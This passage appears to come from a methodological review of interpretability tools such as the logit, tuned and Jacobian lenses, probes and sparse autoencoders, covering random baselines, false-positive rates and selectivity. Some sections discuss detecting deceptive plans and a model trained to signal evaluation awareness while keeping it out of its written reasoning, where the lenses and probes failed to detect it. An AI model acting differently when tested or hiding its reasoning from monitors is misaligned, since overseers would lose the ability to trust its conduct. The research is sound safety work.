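| Sentiment of a film review (BERT) | All layers clearly better | No layer reliably better |
| Part of speech of a word (BERT) | Strong, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers reliably better |
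| Latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia-160M) | Strong even before the first layer | The final layers reliably better |

For the places, the paper randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors that represent the input words. Those vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and a probe could still recover 38 per cent after they had passed through all the random layers. Most of the location information was there at the start, so reading latitude from the last layer isn't enough to show that the network worked out where places are. Accuracy above guessing is therefore weak evidence of what the layers have computed, though these results don't show that trained BERT ignores sentiment, since its later layers tended to give more accurate results than the random ones.

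Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. Researchers often have a language model describe what activates each of an autoencoder's directions, then test how well the description predicts where that direction is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, directions from the randomised models got scores similar to those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. A random network evidently keeps enough information about which word it was given for "active on this word" to be an accurate description.

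The descriptions did differ between trained and randomised models. In trained models, the directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in randomised models still responded to only one or a few. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports that autoencoders from a trained Pythia-1B clearly outperformed those from a random one on most tests that used known labels. So the random-network results discredit certain scores, but not everything researchers have found with the method.

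These experiments all concern correlations, probes or sparse autoencoders, so they don't give a false-positive rate for any lens. The logit lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn to extract information from a random network as a probe does, and its output there should be mostly meaningless. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that, with modern ways of setting initial weights, an untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, which is 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens, multiplied by a random factor that averages one. The lens would still produce a list of the top ten tokens, and a reader could tell only from their probabilities, all near 1/V, that the model barely preferred them to any others. This is a good reason to report probabilities along with ranks.

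A random network is also too easy a test for most claims about lenses. Comparison with one can show that training put "spider" into Sonnet 4.5's readouts, which nobody doubts, but not whether the word reflects a step of reasoning. To test that, researchers need a trained model that sometimes performs the process and sometimes doesn't.

A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes one such test, with a model that silently follows hints. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, slightly better than the 0.690 of a baseline that used only the words of the text. The commenter also ran the lens on versions of the questions without hints, keeping the labels from the hinted versions. It scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter says that the lens "stayed at chance", but if chance is 0.5, as it usually is for such scores, the whole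 interval is above chance. Perhaps the model follows hints more often on some questions, and the lens picked up their subject matter.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning this in its written reasoning. They used the sign as a label for each response and tried to predict it from 22 measures based on the Jacobian lens, which added up the probabilities of words to do with evaluation, real-world use or unrelated topics. None of the measures predicted the sign reliably, and neither did the probes they tried.

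This is the most direct evidence so far that a list of suggestive words can be a poor detector. However, Donnelly and colleagues fitted the lens to the model before its extra training, which may have changed how the model represents evaluations. They also averaged each measure over layers 24 to 58, which could hide a word that appears strongly in only a few layers. The experiment's greatest value may be that every response has a label, so anyone can measure error rates, such as how often a proposed pattern appears when the sign does not.

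### Rare processes

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the process is rare. Suppose a model secretly plans to deceive its user in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a pattern in the readouts appears in 90 per cent of those conversations and 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 conversations, the numbers would be:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive plan | 100 | 90 |
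| No such plan | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged conversations are genuine, or about 1.8 per cent, even though the likelihood ratio is 18, which counts as strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. For half of the flags to be genuine at the same hit rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent. Showing that a rate is that low takes a lot of data. Seeing no false alarms in 100 harmless conversations would not rule out even a rate of 2 per cent.

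The same detector would be far more trustworthy where the process is common. Without special instructions, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained produced its sign in 90.8 per cent of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 7.7 per cent of answers to real users' messages in the WildChat collection. For that model, a hypothetical detector with a likelihood ratio of 18 would be right about 99 per cent of the time when it flagged an answer to an exam question, and about 60 per cent of the time when it flagged an answer to a user's message. An accuracy figure from one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag on another, and the false-positive rate may also change.

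A weak flag can still be useful. Someone would have to read about 1,000 conversations chosen at random to find one deceptive plan, but only about 57 flagged ones. The flag also catches 90 of the 100 cases. This makes it worth using if checking a conversation takes little effort and missing a deceptive plan would do serious harm. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends the Jacobian lens for roughly this use. It says that false positives are likely to be common and that more data on their rate is needed, but suggests using the lens early in an investigation and treating its results as "some but not conclusive evidence". An investigation often begins because a model has already done something odd, which raises the prior. If one such case in five involved a deceptive plan, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability of a deceptive plan to about 82 per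 cent.

The second look adds less if it shares the flag's errors. If another test had the same error rates but erred independently, both would flag 81 genuine cases and about 250 false alarms, and the share of genuine cases would rise from 1.8 to 24 per cent. A similar lens on the same vectors might add almost nothing, because a conversation that only discusses deception could trigger both.

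## Selectivity: three meanings and how each is measured

In Poldrack's sense, a pattern is selective for a process if it seldom appears without that process. Language model researchers also use "selectivity" in two other senses, so a paper that reports high selectivity may have measured something different from a likelihood ratio.

| Term | What it compares | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of a pattern | How often the pattern appears with and without a process | Rate with the process ÷ rate without it |
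| Probe selectivity | How well a trained probe learns real and arbitrary labels | Accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels |
| Task selectivity | How much a representation matters in different tasks | Share of answers an intervention changes in one task − share in another |

Suppose a probe learns to tell from a model's vectors whether a film review is negative. It is right 95 per cent of the time on the real labels and 55 per cent on arbitrary ones, so its probe selectivity is 40 points. Suppose it also detects 90 per cent of negative reviews both when the model has to judge the review and when it has to count the words. The probe's output then has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence that the model is judging the review. If deleting the direction the probe uses changes no answers in either task, there is no task selectivity either.

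If deleting the direction changed the judgements but not the word counts, the direction would be task-selective, even though the likelihood ratio would still be 1. A signal that appeared only when the model judged the review would have a high ratio, but it could be a by-product that no later layer uses.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced probe selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because they worried that a probe could learn a task by itself. If a vector identifies the word the model has read, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of words, including one the model has not learned.

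They trained probes on the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Probe selectivity |
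|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorisation. Shrinking its hidden layer makes it much more selective and barely reduces its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, didn't improve selectivity.

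The control measures how much a probe could memorise, but a probe trained on the real tags may not have needed to memorise them. The large network's scores therefore don't show that memorisation accounts for 92.8 of its 97.3 points. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one network scored 92.3 per cent on the real labels and 93.0 on the control. Its selectivity of −0.7 can't be the amount of information about grammar in the vectors, because that amount can't be negative.

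The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help a probe predict both the real labels and the control labels. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore be the one where words are easiest to identify, even if a later layer represents grammar better.

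### Which controls are informative

Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but this holds only if the probe had a fair chance of learning the control task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the parity task, probes reached at least 99.97 per cent on the real labels and stayed within 0.2 points of 50 per cent on the shuffled ones. Because no rule connects shuffled labels to new inputs, selectivity here is just accuracy on the real labels minus chance. The result is a useful check that the procedure doesn't leak the answers, but it gives little evidence of how much the probe could have memorised. It also doesn't show that the model depends on the direction the probe found, which the paper treats as a separate question.

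Selectivity also depends on the choice of test data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) trained probes to predict statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence appeared in both the training and the test data. Memorising labels therefore didn't help on the test, and the control probe scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. Subtracting that negative score made the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. On two grammatical measures, selectivity was negative because the control labels, which were attached to words, were easier to learn than the true labels, which depend on context. Selectivity on these measures still rose steadily as the model trained. Changes in selectivity within one task are informative even when comparisons between tasks with such different controls are not.

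*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes, which predict character counts, because the test words never occur in the training data, the labels depend on spelling, and each probe is a single linear layer. This is a good answer to the worry about memorised words, but a probe might still do fairly well by estimating word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. Testing on words of equal length would rule this out.

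Ordinary test data can catch cruder memorisation without a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but only 165 of these worked on new examples. The other 426 had only memorised. The test examples were enough to expose them, although the paper says that control tasks were designed to detect exactly this failure. Hewitt and Liang's control is for a subtler one, in which a probe passes the test because the words it memorised occur there again.

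*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that reaches 97 per cent accuracy after a thousand examples allows a shorter message than one that needs thirty thousand, so the measure reflects how many examples a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Hewitt and Liang had seen a related effect when training on fewer sentences made their part-of-speech probes more selective, presumably because a probe can learn the rules behind real tags from a few examples but must learn arbitrary tags word by word.

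The best control depends on what a probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took vectors from a model's written reasoning and copied each one into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. They labelled each vector by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict this label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.84 on average, where 0.5 is chance. A probe might reach this score partly by learning how far into the reasoning each vector occurs. One control would be to shuffle the labels among vectors from the same position, train a probe on the shuffled labels, and test how well it predicts the real ones.

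### Adapting the control to lenses

The tuned lens is a fitted map, so the control task applies to it with little change. A researcher could assign an arbitrary "next word" to every input word, train a second tuned lens on these targets, and see how much of the first lens's performance it matches. A matrix with thousands of rows and columns can memorise many of these targets from the identity of the input word alone. If the arbitrary targets have the same overall frequencies as the real next words, the constant $b_\ell$ should help both lenses about equally and largely cancel out of the comparison.

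The logit lens has nothing to retrain, because its only matrix is the model's own unembedding matrix. Its accuracy on arbitrary labels would be about chance at every layer, so its "selectivity" would again be accuracy minus chance. The lens can't memorise labels, but it can favour certain words whatever the prompt, so the control should keep the lens fixed and change the prompts or the words.

For example, suppose "Spanish" is among the top ten words for 90 per cent of Spanish passages and 15 per cent of German ones. The difference is 75 percentage points and the ratio is 6. This ratio is selectivity in Poldrack's sense, except that it concerns the language of the passage rather than what the model does with the passage. The Jacobian lens needs the same kind of control, since it averages slopes over ordinary text and uses no labels.

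Gurnee and colleagues used control words in this way to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was in a test. They averaged the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" in the Jacobian-lens readouts and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They then compared this score with the results of a second method, which turns vectors into written descriptions. The score separated the positions flagged by the second method from the others fairly well (0.853, where 0.5 is chance).

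Subtracting the control words' scores removes anything that raises the scores of all words together, but not the effect of topic. A conversation about novels would raise the score of "fictional" but not that of a control word like "guitar". Gurnee and colleagues mention this problem and suggest that a language model could filter out such cases. Using control words from the same topic, such as "novel" and "character", would also be stricter.

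### Spanish passages

Gurnee and colleagues use "selectivity" to mean task selectivity. They compare the representations that the Jacobian lens finds to the contents of a global workspace, which in global workspace theory are needed for only some mental tasks. So they predicted that changing these representations would affect a model's answers when the model has to report information or use it flexibly, but not when the information only guides routine processing.

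They tested this on eight short passages, none of which named the language it was written in. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task and replaced the passage's language with another in the vectors at the question's tokens. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the vector's components along the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

The model then said "French" when asked to name the language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Its other answers changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. Across the eight passages, the answers followed the swap on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or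 answer questions that depended on it. The swap had little effect on continuing the passage or detecting the inserted sentence.

The word "Spanish" nevertheless appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. If R is the appearance of the language's name and C is the model's use of the name's representation to produce its answer, then P(R | C) and P(R | not C) are about the same, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The readout may be excellent evidence that the passage is in Spanish, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model is using that representation. Eight passages can't show that the ratio is exactly 1, but even rates of 90 and 70 per cent would give a ratio of only 1.3.

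The swap changed the vectors at the question but not at the passage, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued the text. It also left most of each vector intact, including anything about Spanish that lies outside the two lens directions. So the experiment doesn't show that the model can write Spanish without representing Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim this. They conclude that continuing the text relies on the same information in another form.

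They also suggest that one could define "automatic" processing in a language model as processing that doesn't need these representations, but this would make their prediction true by definition. To test the prediction, someone has to decide which tasks are automatic before seeing what the swap does.

### Counting characters

The readouts were much more informative in the line-length experiment. Number words were almost absent in them while Sonnet 4.5 wrapped its lines, but appeared when the researchers asked for the count. The researchers tested eleven passages and added a task in which the model gave the first letter of the count. For one passage, the model answered "46" when asked for the count and "F", for "forty-six", when asked for the first letter. Number words appeared in the readouts at even more positions in the letter task, although the model never wrote a number in its answers.

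The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The direct answer changed from "46" to "65", and the letter from "F" to "S". The model still broke its lines at the same place. The table compares the results of the two experiments.

| Task | Expected word in the readouts | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Often | Yes |
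| Answer a question that depends on the language | Often | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Often | Rarely |
| Spot a sentence in another language | Often | Rarely |
| Wrap lines at the right width | Almost never | No |
| Give the line length | Sometimes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Most often | Yes |

Task selectivity is high in both experiments, but the readout indicates which kind of task the model is doing only in the second. Its likelihood ratio is uncertain because there are so few passages. If number words appeared for all eleven passages when the model had to answer a question and for none when it wrapped lines, the true rate during line wrapping could still be up to 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The data would therefore support a ratio of about 4, but not necessarily one of 20.

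The ratio also depends on how one defines the process. Number words are good evidence that the model is using a count to answer a question, but a poor test of whether it tracks line length at all, because it also tracks line length when wrapping lines, without number words appearing.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same contrast with other properties of a text, including part of speech, verb tense, British spelling and tone. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. The model chose an adjective when it only had to predict that word, but "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. When it had to name the part of speech instead, "adjective" or a variant of it appeared at three positions in the same passage.

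So the name of a language appears in the readouts whether or not the model needs it, while the name of a part of speech appears mostly when the model is asked for it. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which computations will involve these representations. A researcher interpreting a new word in the readouts therefore has to measure a likelihood ratio for that word rather than reuse the one for "Spanish" or "forty-six".

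### Mentioning a concept and concentrating on it

The comparison condition matters just as much when a prompt includes an instruction to think about something. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while concentrating on something unrelated, such as citrus fruits. "Orange" then appeared in the Jacobian-lens readouts of the copied words. The concept almost never appeared without any instruction, so its appearance looks like very strong evidence that the model can concentrate on request.

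Most of that effect disappears with a better comparison, a prompt that mentions the concept but gives no instruction about it. The concept still reached the top of the readouts on most trials, and the same was true when arithmetic problems replaced the concepts. Asking the model to focus raised the rate only modestly. If the rates were, say, 80 per cent with the instruction and 65 per cent with a bare mention, the likelihood ratio for concentration would be about 1.2.

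Models have some control over these representations. In every model tested, the concept appeared much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it at roughly the bare-mention rate. The mention alone could explain that rate, so the prohibition need not have backfired, although Gurnee and colleagues compare the result with the "white bear" effect, in which people told not to think of something think of it more than if nobody had raised it.

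A related experiment shows that a primed word may reveal little about the model's other representations. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the readouts. They also used a probe for Python code, after removing the part of it that overlaps with lens directions. The probe's output hardly changed in response to the request, although it did change for real Python code. The model had evidently encoded the request without representing the code as Python.

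### "Damn" and the forbidden thought

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, but "bridge" still appeared in the readouts, as did "damn". They repeated the test with 40 concepts and compared the finished model with its base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They counted the trials in which certain words reached the top five at any copied token, in any layer from 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

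| Word in the readouts | Finished model, "don't think" | Base model, "don't think" | Either model, "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues "tentatively" interpret this as a trace of metacognition, in which the model assesses its own thinking. They call the interpretation speculative and say they have no evidence that the words are "causally downstream of the suppression failure itself" rather than of the instruction. Anthropic's summary for general readers is less cautious, saying that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails".

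The rival explanation is that the instruction leads the model to represent these words whether or not it registers a failure. People often write about trying not to think of something and failing, so a model that reads such an instruction might well represent words about failure. The comparison with "think about" can't rule this out because the instruction itself changes. Seeing no "damn" in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is around 11 or more, which is strong evidence about which instruction the model received.

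To test for metacognition, researchers would have to compare failed and successful suppression under the same instruction. This experiment had almost no successes, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial. It also appeared in nearly every trial when the model was supposed to think about it, and merely mentioning it might have had the same effect, so its presence may not reflect a failed attempt to suppress it. The difference between the two models is also inconclusive, because further training may have taught the model to monitor itself or may only have strengthened the association between such instructions and words about failure.

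Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence of introspection must depend on something about the model's internal state that nobody could predict from the input alone. "Damn" doesn't meet this condition. Using only the instruction, a rule that predicted "damn" whenever the model was told not to think of something would be right in about 91 per cent of the finished model's trials.

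Singh and colleagues' own experiments show why the condition matters. Earlier work had found that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers altered their internal vectors. The new experiments added trials that manipulated the prompt instead. Three open-weight models could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference, so they may have been detecting only that something was odd.

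Singh and colleagues reserve the term "introspection" for a second process that takes a representation of the first process as its input. For them, even a signal that nobody could predict from the model's input would not be enough, because a model can rely on its internal state without introspecting, as it does when it classifies the sentiment of a review.

A more direct test of "damn" would keep the instruction but remove the forbidden concept from the model's vectors while the model copies the sentence. The word should then become rarer if it reflects a lapse, but appear about as often as before if it comes from the instruction.

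## Test case: intuitive and deliberate reasoning read from layer curves

Some puzzles have a wrong answer that occurs to people before the right one. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes one that researchers gave to GPT models. The number of lilies on a lake doubles every day, and after 10 days they cover the whole lake. When did they cover half of it? The answer is nine days, but five often comes to mind first. People who get it right often have to notice and reject five, and some researchers have looked for the same sequence in the layers of language models.

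Dual-process theories explain the sequence by distinguishing quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern theories to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s. In Sloman's 1996 version, an associative system works by similarity and closeness in time, while a rule-based system manipulates symbols. Kahneman later popularised the idea in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory remains controversial as an account of how people think.

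Hu and Franke (2024), in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, gave language models puzzles of this kind without letting them write out any reasoning. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. They added statements about personality or about physical or social circumstances, meant to encourage deeper or shallower thinking, and found suggestive evidence that these shifted the models' preferences. Using the logit lens, they then found that the intuitive answer led in the early layers, even when the model ended up preferring the correct one.

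Here, pattern R is that the intuitive answer leads in early layers, and process C is a fast intuition that a slower process overrides. Every question passes through the same layers, and each layer takes about the same time, so "fast" and "slow" can't be literal. The claim has to be that early layers produce one answer and later layers use a different kind of process to replace it with another.

### Springfield against Chicago

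*Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) tested the idea on 18 language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. It used six kinds of task. In five, some items have a wrong answer that is expected to tempt people, called a competitor, and others have a wrong answer that is not.

| Task | Example with a competitor | Items with | Items without |
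|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a capital | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | 42 | 20 |
| Choose a capital from two | The same cities | 42 | 20 |
| Categorise an animal | Whale: mammal, not fish | 6 | 13 |
| Resist a gender stereotype | A carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, not man | 40 | 40 |
| Judge a syllogism | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | 48 | 144 |
| Recognise a distorted image | None | – | – |

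At each layer $\ell$, they used the logit lens to compare the first tokens of the two answers:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{incorrect})$$

The value is negative wherever the wrong answer leads. They summarise the curve with two numbers. "Change of mind" starts from the lowest point of the curve, $m$, and is zero if $m$ is not negative. Otherwise, with $L$ for the last layer, it is

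$$\mathrm{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m$$

"Time to decision" is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{TTD} = \min\{\ell^* : \Delta_\ell \ge 0 \text{ for every } \ell \ge \ell^*\}$$

If the model never settles on the correct answer, the time to decision is $L$. The table shows both measures for three invented curves for a four-layer model.

| Course of the curve | Log-odds at layers 1 to 4 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
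|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer gains, then loses | −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, +1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Wrong answer loses steadily | −2.0, −1.0, +0.5, +1.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Wrong answer leads throughout | −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, −0.8 | 1.2 | 4 |

The paper's latest version still prints "max" where the formula above has "min", which must be a slip. Whenever the model ends up preferring the correct answer, the last layer meets the condition, so the maximum would be $L$ for every such item. The first curve gives 4 either way, but the second would change from 3 to 4. With the printed formula, a model's score could never differ between items with and without a competitor, yet Hu, Lepori and Franke report such differences.

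The name "change of mind" fits the other rows poorly. The second curve scores as high as the first even though no layer after layer one moves towards the wrong answer, so a fixed head start for one word can produce a high score. The third curve scores 1.2 even though the wrong answer ranks above the right one at every layer.

### Results with and without a competitor

Both measures were generally higher for items with a competitor. On items that required recalling a capital, OLMo-2 13B, a middle-sized model, favoured the big but incorrect city in intermediate layers and the capital in later ones. GPT-2 favoured the big city in all layers, while the largest model, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital in all layers. When the wrong answer was not a strong competitor, such as Marseilles for France, all three models favoured the capital in all layers.

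Gender stereotypes and syllogisms were exceptions to this pattern, because change of mind did not separate the two kinds of item as predicted. Hu, Lepori and Franke call these the reasoning-based domains, which makes the exceptions awkward for a dual-process interpretation. People are supposed to need deliberation for syllogisms, whereas it helps little in recalling the capital of Illinois, which nobody can work out from the question.

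Time to decision was also higher with a competitor in these domains, but errors alone could have raised it. Suppose a model with 40 layers settles on the right answer at layer 25 on every item it gets right. If it gets 95 per cent of the ordinary items right and 70 per cent of the tempting ones, its average time to decision is 25.75 for the ordinary items and 29.5 for the tempting ones, because every error counts as 40. The averages differ by almost four layers even though the model settles on correct answers at the same layer in both groups. Restricting the comparison to items that the model answers correctly would remove this effect.

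Middle-sized models tended to score high on change of mind whether or not the item had a tempting competitor. If these models have no intuition to override on ordinary items, their high scores on those items are false positives. The models could still use two-stage processing on the tempting items, but the false positives make a high score in a middle-sized model much weaker evidence for it.

### Word frequency and association

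The exception for the reasoning tasks may simply reflect a bias towards certain answers. In the capitals task, the competitor is by design the most populous city in the state or country, and people presumably write about Chicago more than about Springfield. On items without a competitor, the capital is often the more familiar name, as with Paris and Marseilles. A bias towards familiar names would therefore raise change of mind on the tempting items and lower it on the others. The animals task has a similar imbalance, since "fish" is the wrong answer for the whale and the right one for the salmon.

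For gender stereotypes and syllogisms, both groups have the same two possible answers ("man" and "woman", or "valid" and "invalid"). If each is correct about equally often in both groups, a general bias towards one of them cancels out. So change of mind rose in the three domains where word frequency probably differed between the groups, but not in these two, where the design roughly balanced it. Five domains are too few to prove that frequency is responsible, but Hu, Lepori and Franke don't describe any attempt to match the answers for it.

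The direction of any frequency bias depends on the lens, so researchers would have to measure it for these names. The comparison also uses only first tokens, so if a model splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", the curve compares "Chicago" with "Spring", which has its own frequency.

Chicago might also lead because of its association with Illinois. In that case, it should rank above Springfield mainly in sentences that mention the state, including ones that have nothing to do with capitals, such as "My cousin moved to Illinois and lives in". If frequency is responsible, Chicago should rank above Springfield even in sentences that don't mention Illinois.

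Sloman's first system is associative, so an early lead for Chicago that came from association would fit his dual-process theory. Association is a competing explanation only for the later switch to Springfield, which the dual-process claim attributes to a rule-based process that overrides the first association. The curve would look the same if the model instead added a second association, between "capital of Illinois" and "Springfield", a few layers later.

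### One continuous accumulation

A single process can also favour one answer before settling on another. Georgia Tech's *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would* describes RTNet, a network that gathers evidence until it has enough to choose. The choice favoured by the evidence sometimes changes along the way, although RTNet has no separate stages of intuition and deliberation.

The layers of a language model also add to a running total. Suppose each of 32 layers shifts the log-odds of the correct answer by an amount that varies from item to item, with a mean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other layers. The model then answers 87 per cent of items correctly, but the wrong answer leads on 42 per cent after the first layer. All of those items have a positive change of mind, except the few whose curve is lowest at the last layer. If the mean shift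 is only +0.05 on tempting items, the wrong answer will tend to lead by more and for longer. The same process, with weaker evidence on tempting items, would therefore produce the predicted difference between the two groups in both measures.

Real layers are neither random nor independent, so this model is too simple. Fernando (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found strong continuity in the residual stream from one layer to the next, which fits gradual change but is also compatible with two processes. An experiment would favour two processes over one only if it found an intervention that changes the early lead and leaves the later correction intact, or the reverse.

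### Readouts from layers the lens cannot decode

Change of mind depends on the lowest point of the curve, which makes it sensitive to bad readings. If the logit lens returned only independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at ten early layers, the lowest of those readings would average about −1.5. An item would then score about 1.5 even if the correct answer led at every layer the lens could decode. Such noise might contribute to the high scores of middle-sized models on ordinary items. It can't fully explain the effect of size, because the largest models have even more layers and tended to score lower.

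The measures also don't account for how probable the answers are. If a layer gives Chicago a probability of one in a billion and Springfield one in ten billion, the log-odds are −2.3. The wrong answer's lead is then larger than at any layer in the four-layer examples, even though the lens would rank many other words above both cities.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families and asked how two people were related, with 14 possible answers such as "aunt" and "grandson". Before comparing answers, they added up the logit-lens probabilities of all 14 at each layer. The total became very high only around two thirds of the way through the network. If one relation led another before the total began to rise, that lead would be hard to interpret as a preference about the question.

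Hu, Lepori and Franke repeated part of their work with the tuned lens, for the models that already had one, and found similar results. But they did this only for how well the layer measures predict human behaviour, not for the comparison between tempting and ordinary items. A tuned lens would be an imperfect check of that comparison anyway, because its early readouts favour common words.

### Predicting how people respond

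In a second experiment, Hu, Lepori and Franke asked whether the layers help predict what people do. For the capitals, they recruited 56 people to type answers and 41 others to choose between two cities. They recorded every keystroke of the typed answers, including corrections. For the animals, they used existing data from 108 people whose mouse movements showed whether they veered towards the wrong category before clicking on an answer. They also took people's accuracy and response times on the syllogisms and images from existing studies.

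They first predicted each human measure from the model's final layer alone, using its uncertainty, the rank and probability of the correct answer, and its lead over the incorrect one. Then they added one of 14 measures based on the layer curves and used a Bayes factor to test whether the prediction improved. The prediction often improved, including for change of mind and time to decision, but many combinations of model and measure explained almost nothing. Larger models were not always better predictors, and for the animals they were worse.

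This is closer to Henson's forward inference, because it compares how well two stated accounts predict new data. The first is that the model's output contains everything relevant to human difficulty, and the second is that the intermediate layers add something. The results favour the second. They are less informative about whether people and models use the same process, since an obscure capital could slow people down and delay the model's answer for different reasons. They also don't test how a competitor affects people's recall or choice of capitals, because nobody answered the 20 ordinary capital questions.

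The Bayes factors may also exaggerate the improvement. Fifty-six people answering 42 questions gives about 2,350 responses, but a model's layer measure takes at most 42 different values. The analysis allowed for differences between people, but it allowed for unexplained differences between items only in the syllogisms. If one capital is hard to spell, that quirk counts once for every person who typed it, and a layer measure that happens to fit a few such quirks can look like a strong predictor. The risk is greater for the 19 animals, because the predictions from the final layer alone already used up to 16 coefficients. Shuffling the layer measures among the items and repeating the analysis would show how often a meaningless measure seems to help.

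Hu, Lepori and Franke state their conclusions carefully. They write that models "appear to initially favor" the competing answer, and that the differences between items are "broadly consistent with competitor interference". They see suggestive evidence that similar properties of a question help or hinder both people and models, and they don't try to match particular layers with particular moments of human thought. The names "change of mind" and "time to decision" are bolder, and people tend to repeat names more often than caveats. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* reported that models could follow "processing strategies" similar to those of people.

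### Early layers and fast reading

If depth in a network resembles time in a mind, quick human responses should match early layers and slower ones late layers. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, tested this with data on how people read. In 21 models, they calculated each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, at every layer. They then measured how much surprisal helped predict the effort people put into reading the word, beyond what its length, its frequency and the preceding words explained.

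The human measures differ in speed. Gaze duration is how long the eyes first rest on a word, and in self-paced reading people press a button to see the next word. In the Maze task, which takes longer, they choose which of two words can continue the sentence. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives the improvement from the shallowest and deepest fifths of the layers.

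| Texts and human measure | Logit lens, shallowest | Logit lens, deepest | Tuned lens, shallowest | Tuned lens, deepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 39.6 |
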